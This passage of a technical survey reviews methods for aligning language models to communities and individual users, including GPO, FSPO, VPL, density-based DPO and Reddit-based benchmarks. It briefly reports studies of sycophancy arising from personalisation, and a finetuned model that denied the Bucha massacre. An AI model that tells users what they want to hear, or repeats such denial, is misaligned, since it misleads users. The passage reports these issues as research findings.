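Lin and Wei also varied how much they told the models about the subreddit. The models did better with profiles than with basic metadata, and better still with raw conversations. This makes sense because a 15-word bullet point can record that a forum is sarcastic but is too short to describe what its members are sarcastic about.

Accuracy was lower for subreddits with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei attribute this to models having more text from popular subreddits to learn from. Noisier votes in small subreddits could produce the same pattern. If one or two votes decide the "correct" answer, even a perfect model of the community would score lower. Comparing large and small subreddits only on questions with clear winners would help separate the two explanations.

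If the data explanation is right, it limits the case for descriptions. Small communities have the most to gain from a description because the model has little other information about them, but a short profile evidently doesn't make up for the missing data.

### CARE: the right mixture on the wrong posts

CARE covers 207 subreddits that discussed the COVID-19 pandemic throughout 2020. Wen and colleagues took 2,194 posts that linked to news articles and collected up to five of the most upvoted direct replies to each, 9,947 in all. GPT-5 labelled the tone of every reply with a word such as "sarcastic" or "frustrated", and each word maps to a positive, negative or neutral attitude. Because the communities share a subject, a post's topic reveals less about which community it came from than in CommunityBench. But almost every article appears only once in the final sample, so CARE rarely shows how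 two communities reacted to the same story.

Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then wrote one comment per post under three conditions. The first prompt contained only the article. The second added the subreddit's name. The third also added the subreddit's description of itself and told the model to reason about the community's values before writing.

Naming the subreddit improved the aggregate picture. Wen and colleagues averaged the attitudes in each subreddit and ranked the subreddits from most negative to most positive. The simulated ranking came closer to the real one when the prompt included the name, especially with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Individual posts were different:

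| Model | Context in the prompt | Attitude matches | Tone matches | Sarcastic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 63% | 41% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Name | 62% | 40% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Name, description and reasoning | 60% | 37% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 59% | 36% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Name | 63% | 42% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Name, description and reasoning | 62% | 38% | 22.5% |

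Context did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro predict reactions to particular posts. The community's name helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only enough to match Gemini 2.5 Pro without context.

The sarcasm figures show that a model can get closer to a community's overall rate of sarcasm without predicting individual replies any better. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sarcastic far too often without context. With the fullest prompt its rate was almost exactly right, but its tone matched the real replies less often.

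Gemini had little room to improve on attitude because its score was already close to that of the most upvoted real comment. When Wen and colleagues scored that comment in the same way, it matched only 68% of the time, while a randomly chosen tone matched 40%.

Wen and colleagues also found that context helps some communities and harms others. Adding a subreddit's name improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's tone matching in 79 subreddits and worsened it in 85. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it improved tone matching in 95 and worsened it in 75. These counts are weak evidence of unequal treatment because the sample has at most 12 posts per subreddit. One changed comment moves a subreddit's score by at least 8 points, so chance alone would raise many scores and lower many others.

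### Where a community begins and ends

CommunityBench and CARE both treat a subreddit as a community. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) tried other definitions on 301,429 users of 112 subreddits related to urban well-being. It grouped people by the subreddit where each was most active, by overlap in the subreddits they used (network), by the content of their writing (meaning), by a blend of network and meaning, and by who replied to whom (interaction).

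For each definition, they finetuned a small IBM model, Granite 4.1-3B, to reproduce the replies of people in the ten largest groups, with the group stated in the prompt.

| Definition of a community | Overlap with subreddits | How identifiable the group is from generated text | Similarity to real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subreddit | – | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| Network | 0.586 | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| Network and meaning | 0.522 | 0.224 | 0.157 |
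| Interaction | 0.327 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| Meaning | 0.319 | 0.132 | 0.205 |

The overlap column gives normalised mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. Identifiability is the F1 score of a classifier that guesses the group from the generated text; chance would score about 0.1. The last column is MAUVE, which measures how closely a body of generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1.

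The more a grouping resembled the subreddits, the easier it was to identify its groups from the generated text, and the less the text resembled real writing. A model told to write as a member of a particular subreddit may exaggerate what makes that forum distinctive, much as models can caricature demographic groups.

However, topic could explain much of the identifiability. Subreddits have distinct subjects, and the classifier relies on word frequencies, so it could tell a cycling thread from a housing thread even if the model ignored its instructions. The model may also have learned about a subreddit by name during its original training, which isn't possible for a cluster that an algorithm has just found. Ghaffari and colleagues trained on replies without using preferences, so their results can't show which definition would give people answers they prefer.

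### Learning from what a community accepts

Some communities have no preference labels and have good reasons not to collect them. In a support forum for people with eating disorders, asking members to rank replies could distress them, and outside annotators might misjudge what is appropriate. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes learning from the replies a community already accepts, meaning those that stay up and draw engagement.

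Their method first converts every accepted reply into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Given a new post, it finds the 150 most similar past posts and collects the accepted replies to them. A candidate reply y then gets a score for how crowded its neighbourhood is:

density(y) = (1/k) Σ exp(−‖E(y) − E(y_j)‖² / 2σ²)

Here E(y) is the embedding of the candidate, the y_j are the k accepted replies, and σ sets how close a reply must be to count as near. An accepted reply almost identical to the candidate adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a very different one adds nearly 0. The method treats the candidate with the higher density as the preferred response, then trains on these pairs with standard DPO.

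Gerard and Volkova tested whether density tracks preference by hiding the labels in Stanford's Reddit pairs and checking how often the denser comment was the one voters preferred. The denser comment matched the voters' choice in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the subreddit, compared with 65% to 80% for a reward model trained on the labels. The gap was smallest in r/AskHistorians (72% compared with 74%, on only 164 test pairs) and largest in r/AskSocialScience (64% compared with 80%). Accuracy dropped in all seven subreddits when they estimated density from 1,000 random comments instead of replies to similar posts, so what counts as typical depends on the question.

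Density might partly be a proxy for something simpler, such as length. Gerard and Volkova argue against a fixed bias of this kind because accuracy is higher when the vote margin is wide. But a fixed bias towards detail would produce the same pattern if detailed comments tend to win by wide margins.

They then applied the method to Pythia-2.8B, a small model from 2023, for eating disorder communities on three platforms and Russian-language discussions of conflict on the social network VK. Language-model judges preferred the resulting model's output to that of a model finetuned on the same community's text 54% to 58% of the time. (For the Reddit community, the paper's table gives 53.8% and its prose 58.8%.) They preferred it to the output of a model that only saw examples in its prompt 60% to 66% of the time. Imitating the community's text therefore seems to bring much of the benefit, with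 density adding a modest amount.

The method also needs enough accepted replies to estimate a density. It reached 95% of its best accuracy with 50 training pairs in one subreddit, but needed 1,450 in r/AskHistorians. Gerard and Volkova conclude that small, polarised or fast-changing communities still need human supervision. Small communities are among the least able to pay for that supervision.

### Keeping a stance without the facts

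A model that sounds like a community may only be repeating what its members said about events in the training data. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, tested this by removing the model's knowledge of an event and then asking for the community's reaction. They used posts by Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram about the 2022 Bucha massacre and Mariupol theatre bombing, and posts by American conservatives and liberals about the 2024 Harris–Trump debate.

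They aligned models to each community either by finetuning them on posts from before the event or by giving them a short persona, such as an instruction to act as a Russian military blogger with a pro-Russian perspective.

To remove the facts, they compared the model's internal activity on texts about the event with its activity on texts about similar events. They then switched off the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that this comparison tied most closely to the event. When asked what had happened in Bucha, the altered model described a town in Austria. Its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about Bucha fell from 92.3% to 1.3%, while its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 98%.

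The researchers then prompted the models with anonymised descriptions of events, such as Western media reporting alleged crimes by Russian troops in a Ukrainian town. Experts had already sorted the bloggers' reactions into types. Among Russian posts about Bucha, 66.5% called the massacre staged and 28.6% rejected the allegations for lack of official proof. A classifier sorted the models' replies into the same types. The table gives the divergence between the models' mix of types and the real community's, averaged over the six combinations of event and community.

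| Model | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Aligned, with the facts | 0.08 |
| Finetuned, without the facts | 0.11 |
| Persona prompt, without the facts | 0.13 |
| Aligned to the opposing community, without the facts | 0.30 |
| Not aligned, without the facts | 0.44 |

The stance barely changed, so recall of the particular event can't explain most of the match. It is less clear what the models had learned about the community. The persona prompt specifies which side to take, and a model could know from many other events that pro-Russian bloggers dismiss such reports. Finetuning on the community's posts brought the mixture only slightly closer than a one-sentence persona did. Gerard and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure may leave some knowledge of the event elsewhere in the model.

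The experiment also shows why matching a community is a poor goal by itself. The finetuned Russian model called the reports from Bucha an orchestrated provocation and suggested that much of the footage could be staged. The massacre is well documented, but this denial counts as a success under the divergence score.

### Members who disagree

A single profile fits a community only to the extent that its members agree, and the same studies suggest that they often don't. In CARE, the most upvoted comment matched the community's attitude only 68% of the time. Among the Russian bloggers' posts about the Mariupol theatre, the most common interpretation, that Ukrainian forces were using civilians as human shields, accounted for 28.4%.

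In the 60/40 example, suppose that the 10% of choices that go against each group's majority come from people who consistently disagree with it, so one in ten members of the smaller group always prefers A. The pooled model gives everyone A. A model conditioned on the group gives the smaller group B. This helps the 36% of all users who are in that group and prefer B, but hurts the 4% who are in it and prefer A. The result is better overall, but a minority of the smaller group now gets the wrong answer because of their group label.

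Learning from density can hide disagreement. Suppose 60% of accepted replies to a question take one view and 40% take the other, and the two sets are equally tightly clustered. The majority view then has the higher density, so it is preferred in every pair that compares the two views, and DPO trains on data that looks unanimous. Gerard and Volkova add that people who read without posting, and people who have left, contribute nothing to the signal, although the model may still affect them. They regard the method as a tool for analysis and advise against deploying it without the community's consent and some means of redress.

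A distributionally pluralistic model would express each view in proportion to how many people hold it. To do this, it would need a good estimate of the distribution of opinion, which the models in CommunityBench estimated poorly.

Lin and Wei suggest treating each person as a member of many communities. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on their community data and tested it on SocioBench, which asks models to predict individuals' answers to social surveys. The finetuned model was more accurate than a model prompted with the person's demographic details. The comparison doesn't show that knowledge of communities caused the higher accuracy, because only one of the models had been finetuned on questions about human preferences. A control finetuned on the same questions with shuffled profiles would have tested that.

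Their other result is more directly relevant to dissent. Prompts that combined all of a person's attributes generally predicted survey answers better than prompts with a single attribute, such as religion or social status. The two kinds of prompt produced the same answer less than half the time.

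## Group Preference Optimization: learning a group from a few of its answers

A model given a description of a community has to infer the members' views on anything the description omits. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) instead trains a small network to predict a group's answers to some survey questions from its answers to others. The method, GPO, needs no description of the group and leaves the language model unchanged.

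### From sample answers to predictions

GPO joins a survey question to each of its answer options and runs each combined text through a language model to get an embedding, x. The matching y is the share of the group that chose that option. A question with four options therefore gives four pairs (x, y), and the y values add up to 1.

These pairs go into a transformer, the type of network language models use, but with only six layers. Each known pair is a single token containing both x and y. The options of a new question enter with 0 in place of y. The network scores each of these options, and a final step turns each question's scores into shares that add up to 1.

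In training, each step picks a random group g, reveals a random number m of its n pairs and hides the rest. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to make the hidden answers as probable as possible. The objective is to maximise

E over g and m of Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_1, …, x_n, y_1, …, y_m), with the sum running over the hidden pairs i = m + 1, …, n

The next training step picks another group, which may answer the same questions differently, so the network does better if it learns to predict the hidden answers from the revealed ones than if it memorises one answer per question. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model trains on many small tasks, here one per group, so that it can handle a new task from a few examples. For a new group, the developer supplies its sample answers as input and doesn't change any weights.

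The order of the examples should not affect the prediction, because a group that supports gun control and opposes a tax cut holds the same views whichever question comes first. An ordinary language model marks each token's position and lets it draw only on earlier tokens, so shuffling the examples could change the prediction. Zhao and colleagues removed the position markers and let all the known pairs draw on one another. The unknown options draw on the known pairs but not on each other.

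### Two groups with one description

Suppose two groups of equal size both fit the description "conservative Southerners aged 50 to 64". One is mostly farmers and the other is mostly retired soldiers. The developer knows only the description and wants to predict the last row of this table.

| Question | Farmers saying yes | Retired soldiers saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is religion important in your life? | 85% | 85% |
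| Should the government pay farmers when crop prices fall? | 80% | 30% |
| Should the government lower tariffs on imported food? | 20% | 60% |

A model that sees only the description must make the same prediction for both groups. Its best guess is 40%, which is off by 20 points for each. Suppose that, across the training groups, support for lower tariffs was 8 points lower for every 10 points of additional support for crop payments, and that these two groups fit the pattern. A network that has learned the pattern can predict 20% for the farmers and 60% for the soldiers from their answers about crop payments. For a third group with 70% support for the payments, it would predict 28%.

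The religion question doesn't help, because both groups answer it the same way. The choice of sample questions therefore matters, and later methods try to choose informative ones. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) selects a few questions to ask a new person before predicting their other answers, and *Whom to Query for What* (2026) also selects which people to ask.

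### The 2023 experiments

Zhao and colleagues used two collections of survey data. OpinionQA comes from the Pew Research Center's American surveys. They used 500 contentious questions from it and the answers of 22 groups, such as Republicans, Hindus and people earning under $30,000. GlobalOpinionQA has 2,554 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, and they used the answers from 14 countries.

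The experiments used 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups for training and the rest for testing. For each test group, GPO received 15 answered questions with embeddings from Alpaca 7B and 20 with embeddings from Llama 2 13B. Both models date from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The alignment score for the American groups measures how far the predicted shares would have to move along the answer scale to match the real ones:

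score = 1 − (distance moved) / (N − 1), averaged over questions

N is the number of options. If a prediction puts 10% of a group one step too high on a four-point scale, the score is 1 − 0.1/3, or about 0.97. Even poor predictions score well on this measure, so its useful range is narrow. For the same 22 groups, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) report distances in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* that correspond to about 0.82 for giving every option an equal share and 0.97 for a fresh sample of the group's own respondents. This assumes they scaled distances in the same way, as the values suggest.

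The table gives GPO's scores with Alpaca. The country scores use a different distance, so they are not comparable with the American ones.

| Groups used for training | US groups, sample answers only | US groups, answers plus demographic description | Countries, sample answers only | Countries, ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.798 | 0.780 |
| 60% | 0.926 | 0.916 | 0.820 | 0.782 |
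| 80% | 0.946 | 0.926 | 0.799 | 0.772 |

(The paper's caption for the last two columns names both datasets, but the values fit the country data.) Ignoring the order of the examples raised the score by 0.02 to 0.04, and adding a demographic description lowered it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small transformer lacks the general knowledge to interpret a description of an unfamiliar group, which is plausible because it was trained on at most about 18 groups.

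"Group Preference Optimization" compares its method, GPO, with several ways of adapting the language model itself. Demographic prompts, such as an instruction to answer as someone living in the Northeast, helped somewhat. Putting the group's sample answers in the prompt made the predictions worse than giving no information about the group. Finetuning a separate model on each group's few answers worked better than either kind of prompt, while training a separate reward model for each group worked less well than finetuning.

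After GPO, the next-best method on the American groups was in-context finetuning, which trains the language model itself, across many groups, to use sample answers in its prompt. GPO outperformed it by 7.1% on average, and outperformed the second-best method on the countries by 8.4%. In-context finetuning also took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. The same sample answers hurt an untrained model but helped one trained to use them, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on other groups.

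Another experiment treated each person as a group of one. It used 100 respondents from each of 15 surveys, with 12 of each person's answers as examples and 18 to predict. After training on 40% of these people, GPO predicted the remaining people's answers more accurately than the other methods tested, which included prompts that combined a person's income, religion, age and other attributes.

### How new the test groups were

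The American groups overlap, since every Republican respondent also belongs to other groups, defined by sex, region or ideology. When Zhao and colleagues held out Republicans, many of the same people's answers could still reach the network through the conservative group. The tests on countries and individuals don't have this problem.

All the tests have another weakness. The paper describes holding out groups but not questions, so the network could have learned how other groups answered the test questions. Most of the rival methods had only the test group's 15 or 20 answers, so in-context finetuning is the fairest comparison. A useful baseline would have been the training groups' average answer, which needs no information about the new group. Without it, we can't tell from the scores how much GPO gained from the sample answers.

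### Later tests with survey data

*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) is a partial replication. It used the same countries, with 60% for training, but each country trained on its own data and shared only its network weights. Compared with the original procedure, alignment scores on unseen countries were about 4% higher, and training reached its final level in 634 rounds instead of 1,180. But each of the 634 rounds included six passes of local training, so the comparison doesn't show a saving in computation, and the extra passes may account for some of the higher score. The paper confirms that GPO can be retrained for unseen countries, but it didn't compare GPO with other methods.

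Suh and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained language models to use group labels. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 records of how one group answered one question. The model reads a group label and a question, then predicts what share of the group chose each answer. Training moves these predictions towards the real shares. The table shows the distance between the predicted and real shares on OpinionQA, with lower numbers being better.

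| Model | Label in the prompt | Label and five sample answers | Finetuned on SubPOP, label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.106 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.166 | 0.094 |

Without finetuning, sample answers in the prompt again made models worse, even a much larger one. Suh and colleagues note that their prompt format may be partly to blame. Finetuning made the labels useful, including labels new to the model. For Llama 2 7B, it closed about 43–45% of the gap to the best achievable distance for unseen groups, nearly as much as for groups in the training data. This test used new questions, unlike GPO's.

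They also ran a version of the wrong-user test by giving the model the label of one education level and comparing its predictions with the answers of another. The predictions and answers differed more when the two levels were further apart, as the real groups' answers do. The untrained model did not show this pattern, so at least part of the gain came from using the label.

A label can therefore do more than GPO's results suggested, although it still can't distinguish the farmers from the soldiers. Sample answers can, depending on what they are about. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, built personas from several kinds of public data. Personas built from unrelated sources rarely predicted survey answers better than basic demographics, largely because the sources covered different populations. Personas built from answers to the target survey improved with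 more answers.

Opinions also change with time. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) treats each survey as a record of one population's views on one topic at one moment, and doesn't assume that those views carry over to another survey. Some patterns do carry over. SubPOP's training on Pew questions also cut the distance by 39–42% on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. A service that relied on old answers would still need to check them against new ones.

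Both of GPO's datasets remain in use. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses GPO-style networks as reward models for individual countries, and *APPA* (2026) tests models of up to 3 billion parameters on both datasets. Better general models still need group context. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that GPT-5 matched national opinions best on average, scoring 0.86, but every model matched some countries considerably better than others.

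### Few-Shot Preference Optimization

GPO predicts survey answers but does not generate text. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of training to a policy, using individual users in place of groups. The method, few-shot preference optimization, puts up to eight of a user's past choices in the prompt, each showing the question, both responses and which one the user preferred. A new question follows, and the model learns to favour the response that this user would choose.

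They mainly used IPO, a close relative of DPO. DPO rewards a wider gap between the two responses without limit, while IPO aims for a gap of a fixed size. With the user's choices written as c, it minimises

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log[p(y_w | x, c) / p_ref(y_w | x, c)] − log[p(y_l | x, c) / p_ref(y_l | x, c)]

This training needs many choices from each of many users. Singh and colleagues knew of no suitable public dataset, so they invented the users. For general questions, they created 1,500 personas from combinations of age, location and gender. Language models wrote responses from different viewpoints, and another model judged which response each persona would prefer.

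Short personas made these judgments inconsistent. A simulated user whose persona doesn't mention diet might prefer a vegan recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. When a persona gave no basis for a choice, the procedure picked a response at random and added a matching detail to the persona. This cut the average uncertainty of the choices from 0.64 nats to 0.13. For comparison, a 50–50 choice has an uncertainty of 0.69 nats, and a 97–3 split has about 0.13. Singh and colleagues argue that the random picks also make the personas less stereotyped. However, real people may be much less consistent than these simulated users.

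The table shows how often GPT-4o, given the persona, preferred each method's response over the untuned Llama 3.2 3B's. The users and questions were new to the models.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Choices in the prompt, supervised finetuning | 62.8% |
| IPO without the user's choices | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
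| Untuned model with the true persona | 90.9% |

(The paper labels the supervised finetuning row as GPO, but that method finetunes the language model and has no separate network, so the row is not a test of the module that Zhao and colleagues built.)

Ordinary preference tuning accounts for about two-thirds of FSPO's gain over the untuned model, and the user's choices account for the rest. FSPO won 65.7% of comparisons with one choice in the prompt and 72.1% with four, no better than IPO with no information about the user. It did better than IPO only when the prompt included eight choices.

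### The test on real people

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person picked the better of two responses to each of nine questions, and FSPO used these choices as context. On 11 further questions, participants compared FSPO's response with a baseline's. They preferred FSPO to the untuned model 68.2% of the time, and to a model finetuned on the same data without preference tuning 72.3% of the time.

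The researchers matched the responses for length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so these don't explain the preference. The result shows that a policy trained entirely on invented users can write responses that real people prefer to an untuned model's.

The study doesn't show how much the participants' own choices contributed to their preference for FSPO. Participants never compared FSPO with IPO, which had beaten the untuned model 72.4% of the time on synthetic users without any information about them. They also didn't see responses based on someone else's choices. If those responses had done equally well, the preference for FSPO would reflect better general quality. Most of the questions asked for recommendations, such as podcasts or weekend plans, so the study doesn't establish how FSPO handles contested values.

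A smaller experiment used PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences between chatbot responses, many of them about values. FSPO's reward accuracy on held-out pairs was 82.8%, versus 61.7% for IPO without user context. This is better evidence that context helps, because both models had preference tuning. But Singh and colleagues again report no wrong-user test, and a person's earlier choices may reveal the subject of a conversation as well as their taste.

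### Survey opinions and written responses

In GPO's experiments, the language model supplied embeddings and never wrote a response for a group. Zhao and colleagues explain how the network could choose among drafts or provide the reward for training a policy. They tested neither use, and they list longer responses as future work. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) later adapted GPO to individual chat users.

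A model could match a group's survey answers perfectly and still give its members poor help in conversation. A survey can record that 70% of a group wants less immigration. When a member asks for help with a letter to a newspaper, that figure doesn't determine how long the letter should be, which facts it should include, or whether the model should point out a weak argument.

Researchers who turn survey answers into chat data have to fill in these details. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) rewrites OpinionQA questions as chat messages and pairs a reply that takes the group's most common position with one that takes another position. It uses these pairs to test whether training on a group's opinions makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Like the density method, the conversion hides disagreement within a group, because the most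 common position is always preferred.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) introduces a training method that tries to match a group's whole range of beliefs. In one example, DPO and supervised finetuning both produced responses that leaned towards a belief held by 56% of a group, while the paper's method produced a response reflecting a belief held by 8%. With Pythia-2.8B, the method reduced the divergence from the group's real answers to 0.07, compared with 0.12 for supervised finetuning and 0.35 for DPO.

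GPO keeps a group's split because it predicts the share for every option. But group shares don't show which opinions go together, so finding that out requires answers from individuals. Suppose half of each of two groups supports a new road and half supports a new railway. In one group the same people may want both, while in the other everyone wants exactly one. GPO can't distinguish the two groups because their shares are the same, even though a member who supports the road also supports the railway in the first group but not in the second.

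## Variational Preference Learning and LoRe: turning a user's choices into a vector

FSPO puts a person's past choices in the prompt as text, so the prompt grows with every choice. Another option is to compress those choices into a fixed-length user vector and give it to the reward model along with the response it scores. Variational Preference Learning (Poddar et al.) uses a second network to compute the vector. LoRe, a later and simpler method, makes the vector a set of weights on a few reward functions that all users share. Neither method has to retrain the reward model for a new user.

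### From choices to a distribution

Poddar and colleagues call their method variational preference learning (VPL). Suppose a new user has picked the better of two responses to each of eight questions. A pretrained language model embeds each response together with its prompt. A small network called the encoder combines the two embeddings in each pair, keeping track of which response the user preferred, and then merges the eight results. It outputs a normal distribution over a vector z, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each number in z. VPL draws z from this distribution, joins it to the embedding of a new response y and its prompt x, and passes the result through a final network that outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

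A distribution can represent uncertainty about a user's preferences, which a single vector can't. It should stay wide if the user has only answered questions on which everyone agrees, and narrow after several revealing answers.

The encoder and the reward model train together. The exact probability of a user's choices is an average over every possible z, which is too expensive to compute, so VPL maximises a substitute:

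E[log σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z))] − λ · KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution for one user, and E averages over users, their preference pairs and draws of z from q. (With λ at 1, the expression is a lower bound on the logarithm of the exact probability, which is where the word "variational" comes from.)

The part before the minus sign is the usual Bradley-Terry objective with z added. It is higher when z helps predict what the user chose, so the encoder learns to store whatever distinguishes one user's choices from another's. Nobody has to label the users or specify how they differ.

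The other part is a penalty, with weight λ. It measures how far the user's distribution is from a common starting distribution p(z), the prior, which is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one number in the vector, the penalty before weighting is

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

This is 0 when μ is 0 and s is 1, and about 2.3 when μ is 2 and s is 0.5. It therefore penalizes a vector for carrying information about the user. Without the penalty, the encoder could isolate each training user's vector from the others, and a new user's vector might land in a gap where the reward model was not trained. The penalty also makes it possible to generate plausible users by drawing z from the prior.

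For the language experiments, however, Poddar and colleagues list the penalty's weight, λ, as 0.0001 on their toy dataset and 0 on their main one. The main results therefore test an encoder that outputs a distribution but was trained without the penalty.

### Putting users on the same scale

Training on comparisons doesn't put different users' rewards on a common scale. Suppose the learned reward gap between a short answer and a long one is 2 for Ana, who likes short answers, and −20 for Ben, who likes long ones. Ana picks the short answer 88% of the time and Ben almost always picks the long one. Both have clear preferences, but a policy trained to maximise total reward gains ten times as much from pleasing Ben as from pleasing Ana.

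Poddar and colleagues replace the raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer this response to others:

r′(x, y, z) = average over y′ of σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z))

If the short and long answers are compared only with each other, Ana's rewards become 0.88 and 0.12, a gap of 0.76, and Ben's become roughly 0 and 1, a gap of about 1. This is the Borda count again, computed for one user instead of a pool of raters. It makes very strong preferences look alike, since original gaps of 5 and 20 both give a probability above 99%.

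In a simulated maze, a policy trained on these rescaled rewards reached users' goals more often than one trained on the raw rewards. Dividing each user's rewards by their average did badly.

### A policy that takes the vector

To train a policy p(y | x, z), VPL repeatedly draws a z from the prior, gives it to both the policy and the reward model, and adjusts the policy to increase r(x, y, z). For a real user, the encoder infers z from that person's choices, and the policy uses it with no further training.

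Poddar and colleagues tested this only on simulated control tasks. In one, a point had to move through a maze to the user's preferred spot, and in another, a household robot had to put a bowl where the user wanted it. Policies trained on a pooled reward settled on one goal for everyone or chose more or less at random, while VPL's policies usually reached the user's goal. The method also worked with 100 simulated users who ranked five places for the bowl.

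They didn't train a language model to write responses in this way. With the settings from their main language experiment, a policy trained on vectors drawn from the prior could do badly with real users, because with λ at 0 nothing keeps real users' vectors similar to those draws.

They also warn that a personalised policy may become sycophantic or adapt to a user with harmful aims. As one safeguard, they suggest letting the developer list topics on which the model ignores z.

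### Which questions to ask a new user

As with GPO's survey questions, some questions reveal more about a new user than others. The toy dataset, *Pets*, has two types of user. Both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. A single question can identify a user's type, but only if it compares dogs with cats.

VPL chooses questions by mutual information, which measures how much the answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about z. It samples many small batches of questions and runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each batch, which means 256 patterns for a batch of eight questions. It keeps the batch with the highest expected reduction and can then give that batch to every new user. In the control tasks, the chosen questions worked as well as twice as many random ones.

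The calculation treats all patterns of answers as equally likely, so it can overrate some questions. If 99% of people would reject the rude email from the first section, asking about it is nearly useless, but the calculation gives both answers equal weight. Poddar and colleagues suggest using the method with language models but tested it only on simulated control tasks.

### Users made from ratings

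Poddar and colleagues knew of no large public dataset of people with conflicting preferences, so they made one from UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 response pairs that GPT-4 rated for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each invented user always prefers the response that GPT-4 rated higher on one particular quality. One version of the dataset has two types of user, who judge by either helpfulness or honesty, and another has a type for each of the four qualities.

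The VPL experiments excluded pairs on which every user type agreed. In the two-type version, this left only pairs where the more helpful response is the less honest one, so a reward model without information about the user can do no better than about 50%. With GPT-2, VPL scored 74.8% on two types, compared with 49.8% for an unconditioned model. On four types, the scores were 61.5% and 53.5%.

VPL still beat the unconditioned model when a quarter of each user's answers were reversed. When half were reversed, the answers held no information, and the two models did equally well. When every user cared only about honesty, VPL scored 77.2% and the unconditioned model 77.0%, so conditioning on the vector did no harm.

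These results show that an encoder can identify which of a few rules produced a set of choices. That is much easier than describing a person, since naming one of four types takes only two bits of information and the vector has 512 numbers.

### When the reward model ignores the vector

Kim and Kim trained VPL on newer language models and found that the user vector often stopped carrying information (*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The encoder returned the same distribution whatever choices it received, and the reward model made the same predictions whether it got the user's vector or random noise. This failure is called posterior collapse, because the distribution inferred from a user's choices (the posterior) collapses into the prior. Researchers already knew of it in other models with a similar design, but Kim and Kim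 say they are the first to report it in preference learning.

They suggest two causes. Text preferences are noisy and hard to compress, so z is too unreliable to be worth using early in training. The reward model also receives the full prompt and response, and can predict many choices from these without information about the user.

The small size of the penalty supports the idea that training gets stuck, and suggests that collapse is not the best solution to the objective. At λ = 0.000003, one of the weights they tried, even a penalty of 100 subtracts only 0.0003 from the objective. If the model's confidence matched its accuracy, raising accuracy from 57% to 62% would add roughly 0.02 per choice, about 60 times as much, so a useful vector would improve the objective overall. But once the reward model has learned to ignore z, nothing offsets the penalty, and even a tiny one pulls the encoder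 back to the prior.

Kim and Kim test for collapse by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in each of a user's pairs and running the encoder again. The swapped pairs describe an imaginary user who prefers every response the real user rejected. A working encoder should give these two users vectors that are far apart.

They ran this swap on *Pets*. With Llama 3.2 3B, the mean μ became roughly −μ and the standard deviation stayed the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, neither changed, so the encoder could not distinguish a user from that user's opposite.

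Their other measure is the share of active units, which are numbers in the vector whose mean varies noticeably between users. On the four-type data, VPL had no active units with either Llama model at any of the three penalty weights they tried.

### Training with a mirror-image user

The remedy, swap-guided preference learning, builds the pattern from the successful run into training. It adds a second penalty, where ℓ is the logarithm of the variance and η is a small weight:

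½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The penalty is therefore zero when the two means are opposite and the two variances match. The variances should match because reversing a person's eight choices doesn't change how much information they give about that person.

The method also reshapes the normal distribution into a more flexible one through a series of steps that scale and shift z. Information that reverses when the choices reverse controls the shift, and information that stays the same controls the scaling. Finally, the method uses z to rescale and shift the response's embedding, instead of just placing z beside it.

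The table gives reward accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

| Reward model | *Pets* | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | 60.7 | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| Distributional preference learning | 61.0 | 62.7 | 57.7 |
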